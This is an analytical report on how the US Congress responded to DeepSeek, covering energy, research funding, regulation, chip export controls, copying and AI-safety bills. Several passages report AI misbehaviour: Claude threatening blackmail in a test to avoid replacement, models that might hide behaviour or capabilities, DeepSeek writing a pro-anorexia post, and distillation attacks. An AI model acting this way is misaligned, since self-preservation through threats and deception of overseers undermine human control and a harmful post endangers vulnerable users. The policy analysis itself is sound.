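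Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, brought up DeepSeek because she worried that speculation about AI would raise household bills. She said gas prices had risen 5.3% the day after Trump announced Stargate and fallen 8% after the news that DeepSeek used 50% to 75% less energy. Her figures suggest that traders did not believe in the Jevons paradox, at least that week. Schmidt, who did believe in it, had just told her that reasoning systems were driving the new demand because they go back and forth through thousands of steps, while the older ChatGPT simply turned language into language.

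The parties agreed that the country needed more power but disagreed about how to generate it. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, said there was no time to build enough renewables and the transmission lines they require, and he proposed small nuclear reactors on the sites of closed power plants. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said a new gas plant took five years because turbines were scarce, while solar could be running within a year. Turk said that solar, wind and storage would provide 93% of the capacity added in 2025 and that repealing two tax credits for clean power would slow construction. Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, objected that solar and wind look cheap only if the cost of transmission and backup plants is ignored.

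Schmidt wanted every source of power, but his timetable favored the sources that companies could connect soonest, which in 2025 were mostly solar and batteries. A member who believed the race would be over in a few years had a good reason to keep the tax credits, whatever they thought about climate change.

The best evidence for faster permits came from Manish Bhatia of Micron, the American memory chip maker. He described a transmission line of about 300 miles in the Northwest, from Boardman to Hemingway, that had been in planning for almost 20 years. Its backers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on permits without starting construction. That delay would be worth fixing even if China had no AI industry.

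Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, wanted an argument strong enough to persuade the public to waive environmental rules. He asked Wang what winning would mean, noting that the Manhattan Project's scientists had known they were building a bomb. Wang said AI could strengthen the economy, speed up science and serve as a weapon. If China got ahead, he added, authoritarian governments could use it to eventually take over the world. Bentz still complained of a race to "a goal that is not as clear as I would like". A race without a clear goal can justify waiving one rule after another, with no point at which the waivers should end.

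### Research money and foreign scientists

Democrats agreed that the US was in a race with China but accused the administration of losing it. At the DeepSeek hearing, Lofgren criticized cuts to federal agencies and said she feared "substantial cuts" to the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. She said American scientists faced "uncertainty, distrust and reduced funding".

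Doris Matsui of California took up the argument at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, saying that more than 75% of American researchers in one survey were considering leaving the country. Debbie Dingell of Michigan told Republicans that nobody wins a race by slashing their own tires. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said China was spending more than twice as much as the United States on fusion energy while Washington cut research.

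Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Schmidt about immigration, citing "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Seven of its eight authors were immigrants, Auchincloss said, and the eighth was a grandson of refugees. He asked whether America could beat China in AI if the administration's treatment of foreign students and universities continued. Schmidt said no. He said Chinese-born researchers had often contributed to key papers and would take their knowledge to China if the United States forced them out.

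Guthrie had made Schmidt the hearing's central witness, so Republicans could not easily dismiss this answer. Schmidt also criticized the administration's attempt to impose a 15% cap on the overhead costs universities can charge to research grants. He said the damage to American research would harm the country for 50 years.

Basic research often takes decades to produce results, and Schmidt expected superintelligence within one decade, so closing a laboratory in 2025 might not affect a race that ends in 2035. Losing trained people matters sooner, because an engineer who leaves for Beijing or London can start work there within weeks. The Democratic case for outpacing China is therefore strongest on visas and jobs. The case for long-term science grants is still good, but it doesn't depend much on DeepSeek.

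The argument also conflicts with Hawley's and Moolenaar's proposals to cut research ties with China. They saw Chinese collaborators as a way for American knowledge to leak out, while Schmidt saw them as talented people America should keep. A researcher can be both. A visa policy can distinguish a scientist who wants to settle in California from one who will return to a military laboratory, but banning whole institutions or broadly discouraging foreign students are poor ways to tell them apart.

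Members of both parties supported research. In December 2024, the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which Obernolte led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, recommended giving researchers more access to computing power. Obernolte was still promoting that recommendation when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, testified about the administration's AI plan, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

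### Cruz and the European example

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case for fewer rules. He called a hearing for 8 May titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". All four witnesses were technology executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

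Cruz did not mention DeepSeek in his opening statement, but Alper and Godoy of Reuters reported that his committee was looking to cut regulation after DeepSeek's success and that the American technology industry had "seized on that development" to lobby for favorable policies.

In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said that Congress chose to regulate the internet lightly in the 1990s, including through a ten-year moratorium that stopped states from setting their own internet taxes, and that American technology companies flourished. Europe regulated heavily. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, he said, but by 2025 America's was more than 50% larger, and European companies received only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. He accused Biden of trying to copy Europe's mistake.

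Cruz's comparison of the American and European economies is weaker evidence against regulation than it sounds. He credited the American lead to technology and shale, but internet rules had nothing to do with shale. Guthrie had told his committee that the two economies were of similar size in 2008. If both men were right, Europe had lost no ground in the first dozen years after Congress deregulated telecommunications. Exchange rates also affect these totals a great deal. Europe's main AI law entered into force only in August 2024, so it can explain very little of the gap. Older European rules may well have discouraged start-ups, but Cruz's totals don't show how much of the gap came from those rules rather than from smaller capital markets or more expensive energy.

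China's example doesn't support having no rules either. The country has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, including what they may say about politics, and DeepSeek built R1 under those rules. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was therefore wrong when he told the House hearing that the Chinese Communist Party was moving ahead with "zero regulations". The rules probably burden a company's chatbot more than its research, which suggests that the kind of rule matters more than the number of rules.

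Altman had welcomed regulation when he last testified, two years earlier. This time he said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and he asked for sensible rules that did not slow the industry down. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to move fast, but she thought government standards would help. She asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to help develop standards. Altman said no, though he thought they could be helpful, and the other three said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Cruz had just warned that even supposedly benign regulation could choke innovation, and had mocked official guidance on best practices as Orwellian,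 but three of the executives he had invited evidently saw some official standards as useful. A common standard can save a company from having to prove to each customer separately that its product works.

Cruz and Cantwell both opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which Warren and Hawley had asked the administration to strengthen. Cruz thought limits on selling American chips abroad would hand those markets to China. Smith of Microsoft said the winner of the race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. By that measure, a chip sold to Malaysia is a gain, but Warren and Hawley would first have asked where it might end up.

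### One national rule for AI

Supporters of the plan to override state AI laws relied heavily on the argument that the US had to outpace China. Wang told the House committee that American companies could not cope with 50 different standards, and that Chinese companies would "race ahead on innovation" while American ones worked out how to comply with each. Obernolte counted 958 AI bills pending in state legislatures. He said a large company like Scale AI could afford the lawyers, but two people at Caltech trying to start the next one could not.

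Obernolte's point about small companies is persuasive, although many of the 958 pending bills will probably never pass. In their exchange, neither he nor Wang named a state law that had already slowed an American model. The comparison with China is also incomplete, because a state law on AI products generally applies to any company that offers them in that state. DeepSeek would have to comply in California just as OpenAI would. American companies would still be at a disadvantage, though a narrower one than Wang described, because they do more of their business in the United States and some state rules might cover the development of a model as well as its sale.

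The race with China also does not determine what a national rule should contain. Wang asked for one federal standard, "whatever it may be". By his reasoning, a strict standard would work as well as a lenient one, provided it replaced the 50 state ones. He favored tighter controls in fields such as medicine and finance, and freedom elsewhere. Peters wanted Congress to override the states and set national standards for privacy and AI. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted any AI regulation to start with strong limits on the data that companies collect. Turk wanted to require that government weapons experts test new models, which is close to the vetting that Altman called disastrous a month later.

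Some Republicans distrusted a federal rule because it might go too far. Russ Fulcher of Idaho warned Wang to be careful what he asked for, because the federal government could be a friend or "a very ugly big brother". A member could share Wang's fear of China and still prefer state laws to a federal law that went too far or did nothing.

Cruz had told the May hearing that he would soon introduce a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox" that would, among other things, prevent needless state overregulation. He unveiled the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. It would let AI developers apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations while they tested or temporarily offered a product (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz proposes program to waive federal regulations*). Waiving federal rules does not exempt a company from state laws, so the bill did not address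 Wang's complaint.

Cruz still wanted a federal standard to override state laws. Kratsios, who testified at a hearing that day, supported the idea. He called the varying state laws "anti-innovation" and said they gave more power to the big companies that could afford to comply. But Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that Cruz did not say what the federal standard would contain.

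## The case for treating advanced AI itself as the danger

Eric Schmidt told the House in April 2025 that America had to reach superintelligence before China did. In the first half of 2025, a few members of Congress worried about what such a system might do, whoever built it. Their most vivid examples came from experiments on an American model, Anthropic's Claude. The main bill to come out of this concern that year, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make developers submit powerful models for government testing. The bill does not mention DeepSeek, and its threshold for a powerful model is too high to cover R1.

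### The surprise the Select Committee feared

The House Select Committee on China published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), led with data collection, propaganda and stolen technology. Most of the report's recommendations followed from those complaints, but in the last group the committee asked agencies to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI".

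The committee took DeepSeek's emergence as a warning that China could still innovate quickly despite American efforts to stop it. It wanted the national security agencies to monitor China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. The agencies might do this by identifying the most important researchers, data centers, energy projects and chip-smuggling networks. They would also include AI in their war games and write contingency plans for problems that might arise as the two countries competed to build AGI. The committee also wanted the Senate to confirm the head of the Pentagon office that handles export controls, so that security would count for more in licensing decisions.

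Nearly all of this concerns Chinese capability. The committee gave the example of an adversary whose AI gained it a decisive advantage before a war started, but did not mention a system escaping its own developers' control. In one item, the committee also asked agencies to work with American companies on standard benchmarks and to evaluate the most advanced models "for safety and security". An agency that did this properly would also look for dangers in American models. The contingency plans could have covered an accident in a Chinese laboratory too, though the committee did not ask for that.

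### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Ten weeks later, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on AI and authoritarian states. The committee had promised in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) to examine how America could outpace regimes like China's, and Moolenaar opened with the space race and the Cold War. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that the discussion soon moved beyond competition with such regimes.

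Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said that advanced AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He did not say who would judge whether a system met that standard, and researchers have no agreed test for it. He also warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans.

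Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and the other toward superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider narrow talks with China about limits each side could verify.

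Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called winning the race "necessary, but not sufficient". He described an experiment in which his company gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional firm's email. The messages implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless it could stay in operation. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, but that nobody had yet seen this outside an extreme experiment.

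That experiment made a stronger impression than anything DeepSeek had done. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was disturbed by "the idea that my computer could turn on me". Clark told him not to worry, since American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to test a model for such hidden behavior. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

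Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by "any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory checks by an outside party. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned about AI that does its own research and development, and asked which red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall's answer was a system that could build its own successors. He did not limit this answer to Chinese systems. Moran agreed, then added that America had to win the race.

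Of the 16 members recorded as present, these five raised loss of control or asked for checks on dangerous systems. Others came close to doing so. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions, but he trusted American companies to follow such norms and worried mainly about China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, compared the pursuit of superintelligence to the Manhattan Project and wanted America to succeed first.

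Observers who had long wanted Congress to take AGI seriously were pleased. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, said such awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted a description of the hearing as the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever had, though he still found too much obsession with beating China. At least one member who attended, the Indiana Democrat André Carson, took away the more conventional lesson. He recalled at a 2026 hearing that the earlier one had made the stakes of the competition with China very clear (Carson, in *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*).

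### DeepSeek and harmful requests

The hearing produced one piece of evidence about the safety of DeepSeek's own model. Krishnamoorthi's staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy choice. Claude refused, while DeepSeek replied that it was happy to help and wrote the post. Clark said Anthropic had studied systems from companies like DeepSeek and found the same dangerous abilities as in American models, including in biology, but without the measures American companies take to limit them. The main safeguard Anthropic found, he said, was training to follow Communist Party doctrine.

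The result of a single prompt is anecdotal, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another attempt. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Clark had an interest in the comparison. Even so, both findings point to a danger that doesn't depend on where DeepSeek stores its data, since moving the servers to Virginia would not make a teenager with an eating disorder any safer.

Krishnamoorthi drew a different conclusion. He turned to DeepSeek's privacy policy and then to the No Adversarial AI Act, which he and Moolenaar introduced that day to keep Chinese models out of the federal government. Because the act covers only federal use, it would not address the blog post's concern about teenagers using chatbots. The committee's April report had made even less use of this kind of evidence. It cited a Cisco study of security risks in DeepSeek's model only to support a point about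 sending data to China.

A rule requiring DeepSeek to train its models to refuse harmful requests would have a limited effect because anyone who has the weights can remove that training, as DeepSeek's own engineers have warned. The same is true of American models with open weights. Beall raised this problem when he asked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, at what level of capability it would become unacceptable to publish a model that someone could turn into a weapon. He said Chinese developers could download American open models and improve them with the chips they already had, which would undermine the export controls. None of the members who spoke after him proposed a limit.

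### Whether racing adds danger

In early February 2025, nine days after Nvidia's record loss, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) reported a warning from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that the panic over DeepSeek had set off an arms race that could make superintelligence more dangerous. Few members of Congress repeated this warning. Bengio objected to spending heavily on computing power without oversight. The next day in Paris he presented the first International AI Safety Report, which called for tighter regulation and noted that safety research received a tiny fraction of AI investment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

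The argument is that developers take less care when they think their lead is short. A company that believes it is a year ahead can hold back a model for three months to fix a flaw, but one that believes it is only three months ahead would lose its whole lead by waiting, and will be tempted to release the model and fix the flaw later. R1 convinced many people in Washington that the American lead was short, so it could have made American AI more dangerous even if R1 itself was harmless. Sam Altman's turn against mandatory vetting between 2023 and May 2025 fits this account, though OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to oppose vetting.

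Opponents of new safety rules reply that if Americans slow down and the Chinese do not, the most powerful systems will be Chinese. Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research group, told the June hearing that the United States could lose if it "take[s] counsel of our fears". He suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, as saying that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

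Mahnken's suspicion was too sweeping, given the warnings about misuse in DeepSeek's own paper on R1. But a few paragraphs in a technical paper don't show that a government would stop a dangerous project, and Mahnken could fairly ask for better evidence of restraint before relying on it. He was not against all regulation. When Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken first named leaving everything to the free market.

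Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but also that "safety and speed are conflicting values". Clark disagreed, comparing AI to cars, which sell better because seat belts and airbags make people feel safe. The comparison works for some dangers, since a business will pay more for a model that doesn't blackmail its executives. But a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon mostly protects strangers, so the customer has little reason to pay for it. American law has also required seat belts in new cars since the 1960s, so the car industry is a poor example of safety without regulation.

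Beall had a better answer to Johnson's problem. He said America's speed matters relative to China's, so Washington could adopt safety rules while using export controls to keep China from catching up. Chip controls would then give American companies time for testing, but this works only if they use the time that way. The chip bills don't require them to, and a company could instead use a longer lead to build its next model sooner.

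The disagreement also depends on how likely people think loss of control is. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, an American victory in the race offers little protection, and delay is valuable almost regardless of what China does. If companies can control such systems fairly easily, it matters much more which government has them first. Clark thought both dangers were real but that Americans could handle the risk of losing control: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". He therefore recommended stronger chip controls first and federal testing second.

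Clark was more cautious about making the tests compulsory. He told Khanna it was too early because experts first had to agree on what to test, ideally within a year. He had told the committee that extremely powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. On that timetable, Congress would have had only a few months to turn the agreed tests into law before such AI might arrive.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

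Three months later, on 29 September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would make participation in testing compulsory. Hawley had treated Chinese AI as the threat in S. 321, but the new bill applies to powerful models from any country.

The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release or sell an advanced model in American commerce without complying, and the ban would expressly cover open publication. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

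Government testers would estimate how likely each model was to cause harms such as weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and damage to the labor market. They would also look for "scheming", which the bill defines as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it would technically cover a chatbot that writes 500 words when the user asked for 200. Such breadth would be a serious flaw in a criminal statute, but it matters less in a program that mostly collects data.

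The bill would require developers to take part in its program and supply the required information, but it sets no score that a model must reach. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated this requirement by reporting that a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. A company could legally release a model the day after receiving a government report that the model schemes against its operators. The secretary of energy would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing, and the program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law before any of these rules or options took effect.

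The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure that the AI Diffusion Rule used for closed weights. R1, the model that alarmed Congress in January, would have been exempt. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for V3's official training run. Even with every chip running at top speed, that would come to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and turning V3 into R1 added comparatively little. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

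A larger Chinese model would fall under the bill if its developer offered it to Americans, but DeepSeek probably wouldn't give its training data to the US government, which would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. American companies would find it much harder to avoid complying. This partly supports the complaint that safety rules burden only the American side, though the burden in this case is a test that no company could fail.

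Neither the bill nor the sponsors' press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), mentions DeepSeek or China. In the release, Hawley complained about the growing and underreported risks of "Big Tech", and Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market. The two senators had been working on the subject since well before R1. *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (Roll Call, 2024) included a 2023 effort by the two among several proposals to supervise advanced AI.

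The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to waive rules for AI developers, so he had little reason to advance a bill that imposed a new rule on them.

### From a few members to competing bills

Probably fewer than 20 of the 535 members of Congress treated advanced AI itself as a serious danger in the first half of 2025. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which provides the best available count, though a later one, used Anthropic's Claude to research every member's statements and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. It found about 20 members who took AGI seriously, roughly a third of whom were worried only or mainly about losing to China. The count is rough, as the paper acknowledges, and may have missed members who had said little in public. It also included statements from as early as 2023, so some of these members had reached their views long before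 R1.

The group grew in 2026, mostly because of what newer models could do. At a House roundtable that April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*). In July, Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill followed a hack by an OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, members of both parties were offering proposals amid fears that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. LaCasse traced those fears to recent cyber incidents (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel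 US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

Some of the new proposals went well beyond testing. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked senators for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, but urged them to let states go further. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

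A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The ban would extend to warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Claude had attempted blackmail in the experiment that worried Dunn, so a broad reading of that clause might cover models that companies were already selling.

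Casar acknowledged that some people opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and his bill would have the new department and the State Department seek one. Khanna, by then the Select Committee's senior Democrat, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump was still describing a race that week, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and his opposition to regulation was one reason Congress remained far from consensus (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

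## What the evidence shows about DeepSeek's chips, copying and data collection

Members of Congress based their positions on claims about where DeepSeek got its chips, whether it copied American models and what happened to its users' data. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a House Select Committee on the CCP report that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released on 16 April 2025, is the fullest collection of those claims. The committee was right that DeepSeek stores Americans' data in China and censors political answers. American AI companies have since given more evidence that DeepSeek took material from their models, though not that R1 depended on that material. The evidence of smuggled chips is much weaker, and DeepSeek could have legally bought most of the chips it is estimated to have.

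### Where the committee got its facts

The House Select Committee on the CCP had some evidence of its own, including Chinese company filings, meetings with American AI executives and a letter from OpenAI. It concluded from the filings that Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, although they are separate companies on paper. For most of its other findings, the committee relied on outsiders' work. It took its chip count from SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, and its censorship figure from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models. Its claim about China Mobile came from Feroot, a security firm. The committee described no technical tests of its own, and it sometimes presented a source's estimate as an established fact.

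*DeepSeek Unmasked* recommended preparing for strategic surprise, but most of its recommendations concerned export controls. It recommended more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose budget had not grown with its duties, and controls on the H20 and on the machines for making such chips. It also recommended rewards for people who report violations, limits on remote use of American chips, and location checks on chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely. The Chip Security Act, introduced a month later, included location checks.

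A less noticed proposal would have officials define dangerous AI models partly by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, and not just by the number of computing operations used to train them. Such a definition might have covered R1, whose training used far fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁶.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is easy to reproduce. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, for a total of 2.664 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reached the same total by this method. Training V3 to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and the final stage, training it to follow instructions, took 5,000, which brings the sum to 2.788 million. Multiplying that by an assumed rent of $2 an hour gives DeepSeek's figure. The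 company's 2,048 H800s could have done the work in 57 days.

The number of hours is also physically plausible, so V3 can be explained without assuming a secret cluster of better chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in all. To finish in that time, each H800 would have needed to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a sixth of its top speed in the low-precision arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of the work.

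Turning V3's base version into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same rental rate, according to an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*. This led to a second misleading figure, the $300,000 that the subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave as the cost of making R1, though the article itself added the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together the two stages come to about $5.9 million.

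That total leaves out earlier research, salaries, the purchase of the chips and the trial runs for R1, which DeepSeek did on a smaller model using A100s. The committee reported that DeepSeek had received at least $420 million in initial funding, so V3's official training run cost little more than 1% of that amount. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated for SemiAnalysis that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

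CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* concluded that DeepSeek was far from a scrappy startup. That is fair, but DeepSeek never claimed to have built the whole company for $6 million. The mistake was comparing the price of one training run with American companies' spending on data centers, which they would use for many models and millions of customers.

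### Sixty thousand chips

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips of four kinds. The number of each kind matters more than the total, because the kinds came under export controls at different times.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Chinese companies could buy it without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
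| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Almost never, since it was new when the October 2022 rule covered it |

If DeepSeek and High-Flyer bought the A100s, H800s and H20s while they legally could, only the H100s, a sixth of the estimate, suggest a violation. Even those may not have been in China, because DeepSeek could have rented them in another country.

The House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export to the PRC". SemiAnalysis's estimate of the company's chips does include 30,000 A100s, H800s and H100s, which the controls covered by late 2023. But the committee's sentence could easily be read to mean that DeepSeek had obtained them all illegally, when it could have bought the A100s and H800s before the restrictions applied. In its press release, the committee went further and wrote that DeepSeek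 was reportedly "developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips the company could use for all its work, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips to train V3.

The smuggling evidence came mostly from Singapore, where police raided 22 places after R1's release and arrested at least nine people. Prosecutors charged three. The committee said the charges concerned illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline it cited describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. In another Reuters headline, a minister says only that the servers may have contained such chips. A third headline, from Tom's Hardware, does name DeepSeek as the destination. The arrests are decent evidence that someone was diverting servers, but they don't establish that any reached DeepSeek or that it trained R1 on them.

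The committee also returned to Nvidia's large sales through Singapore, noting that chips actually shipped there brought in less than 2% of the company's revenue. The figures don't show where the rest went. When the report was published, the Commerce Department was still investigating whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips through Singapore. The committee's proposed whistleblower rewards and location checks are a good idea because they would help officials find out where the chips went.

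### Nvidia's help

The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained records from Nvidia, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026. He wrote that "extensive technical support" from Nvidia had allowed DeepSeek to get nearly the best available performance out of H800s. He quoted passages from the records that credited an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and boasted that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours.

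Both passages appear word for word in DeepSeek's V3 paper, which credits DeepSeek with the co-design. An Nvidia employee may have copied them into a summary of DeepSeek's published results, so they are poor evidence of what Nvidia contributed. Moolenaar quoted only a few phrases and may have better documents, and Nvidia probably gave such a capable customer some help. He also claimed that Nvidia's support had dramatically improved R1, but both passages concern V3.

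Moolenaar accepted that there was no public evidence that DeepSeek was a military contractor when Nvidia worked with it. The evidence of military use came later. He cited a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese procurement records and reports that military hospitals and mobilization planners were using DeepSeek's models. But anyone can download those models, so the Chinese army's use of them does not establish that DeepSeek works for the army.

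Moolenaar had a stronger argument about the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that their chips will not serve military users. If Nvidia could not foresee who would benefit from its work with DeepSeek, its certifications about other Chinese customers may be unreliable. He asked the Commerce Department for stricter guidance, even if that stopped H200 sales to China.

### Whether the controls failed

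R1 is weak evidence that export controls cannot work, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy freely for most of 2023. The better criticism is that the controls came too late. Warren and Hawley blamed the year-long delay in restricting the H800, but even a perfect rule in October 2022 might not have prevented V3.

High-Flyer's computing cluster had 10,000 A100s, according to the committee. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, the cluster could have performed the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train V3 in about five weeks. At a tenth, it would have taken four months. The A100 lacks the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used for V3, and the company's researchers also needed chips for other work. Without the H800s, DeepSeek would probably have finished V3 later or made it smaller, but High-Flyer had enough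 computing power to attempt it.

The controls very likely slowed DeepSeek as well, though nobody knows by how many months. Liang's complaint about the chip embargo, which members of Congress often cited, came from a July 2024 interview. At the time, High-Flyer was paying for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which published a translation. Since Liang had plenty of cash, his complaint probably reflected a real shortage of chips.

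A chip shortage also matters less for one 57-day training run than for running hundreds of experiments and serving millions of users. Chinese developers could therefore produce an excellent model now and then despite having much less computing power than their American rivals, so R1's success doesn't rule out such a gap.

### How companies detect copying

A developer distilling a rival's model gains most from answers that include the reasoning, because its own model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The developer can also use the rival's model to grade answers from the model it is training, and then train on those grades. This method may leave no recognizable phrases in the finished model's output.

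A company can check its logs for signs that someone is copying its model. A single request to analyze some data looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill, suggest copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers by comparing internet addresses and other details attached to the requests.

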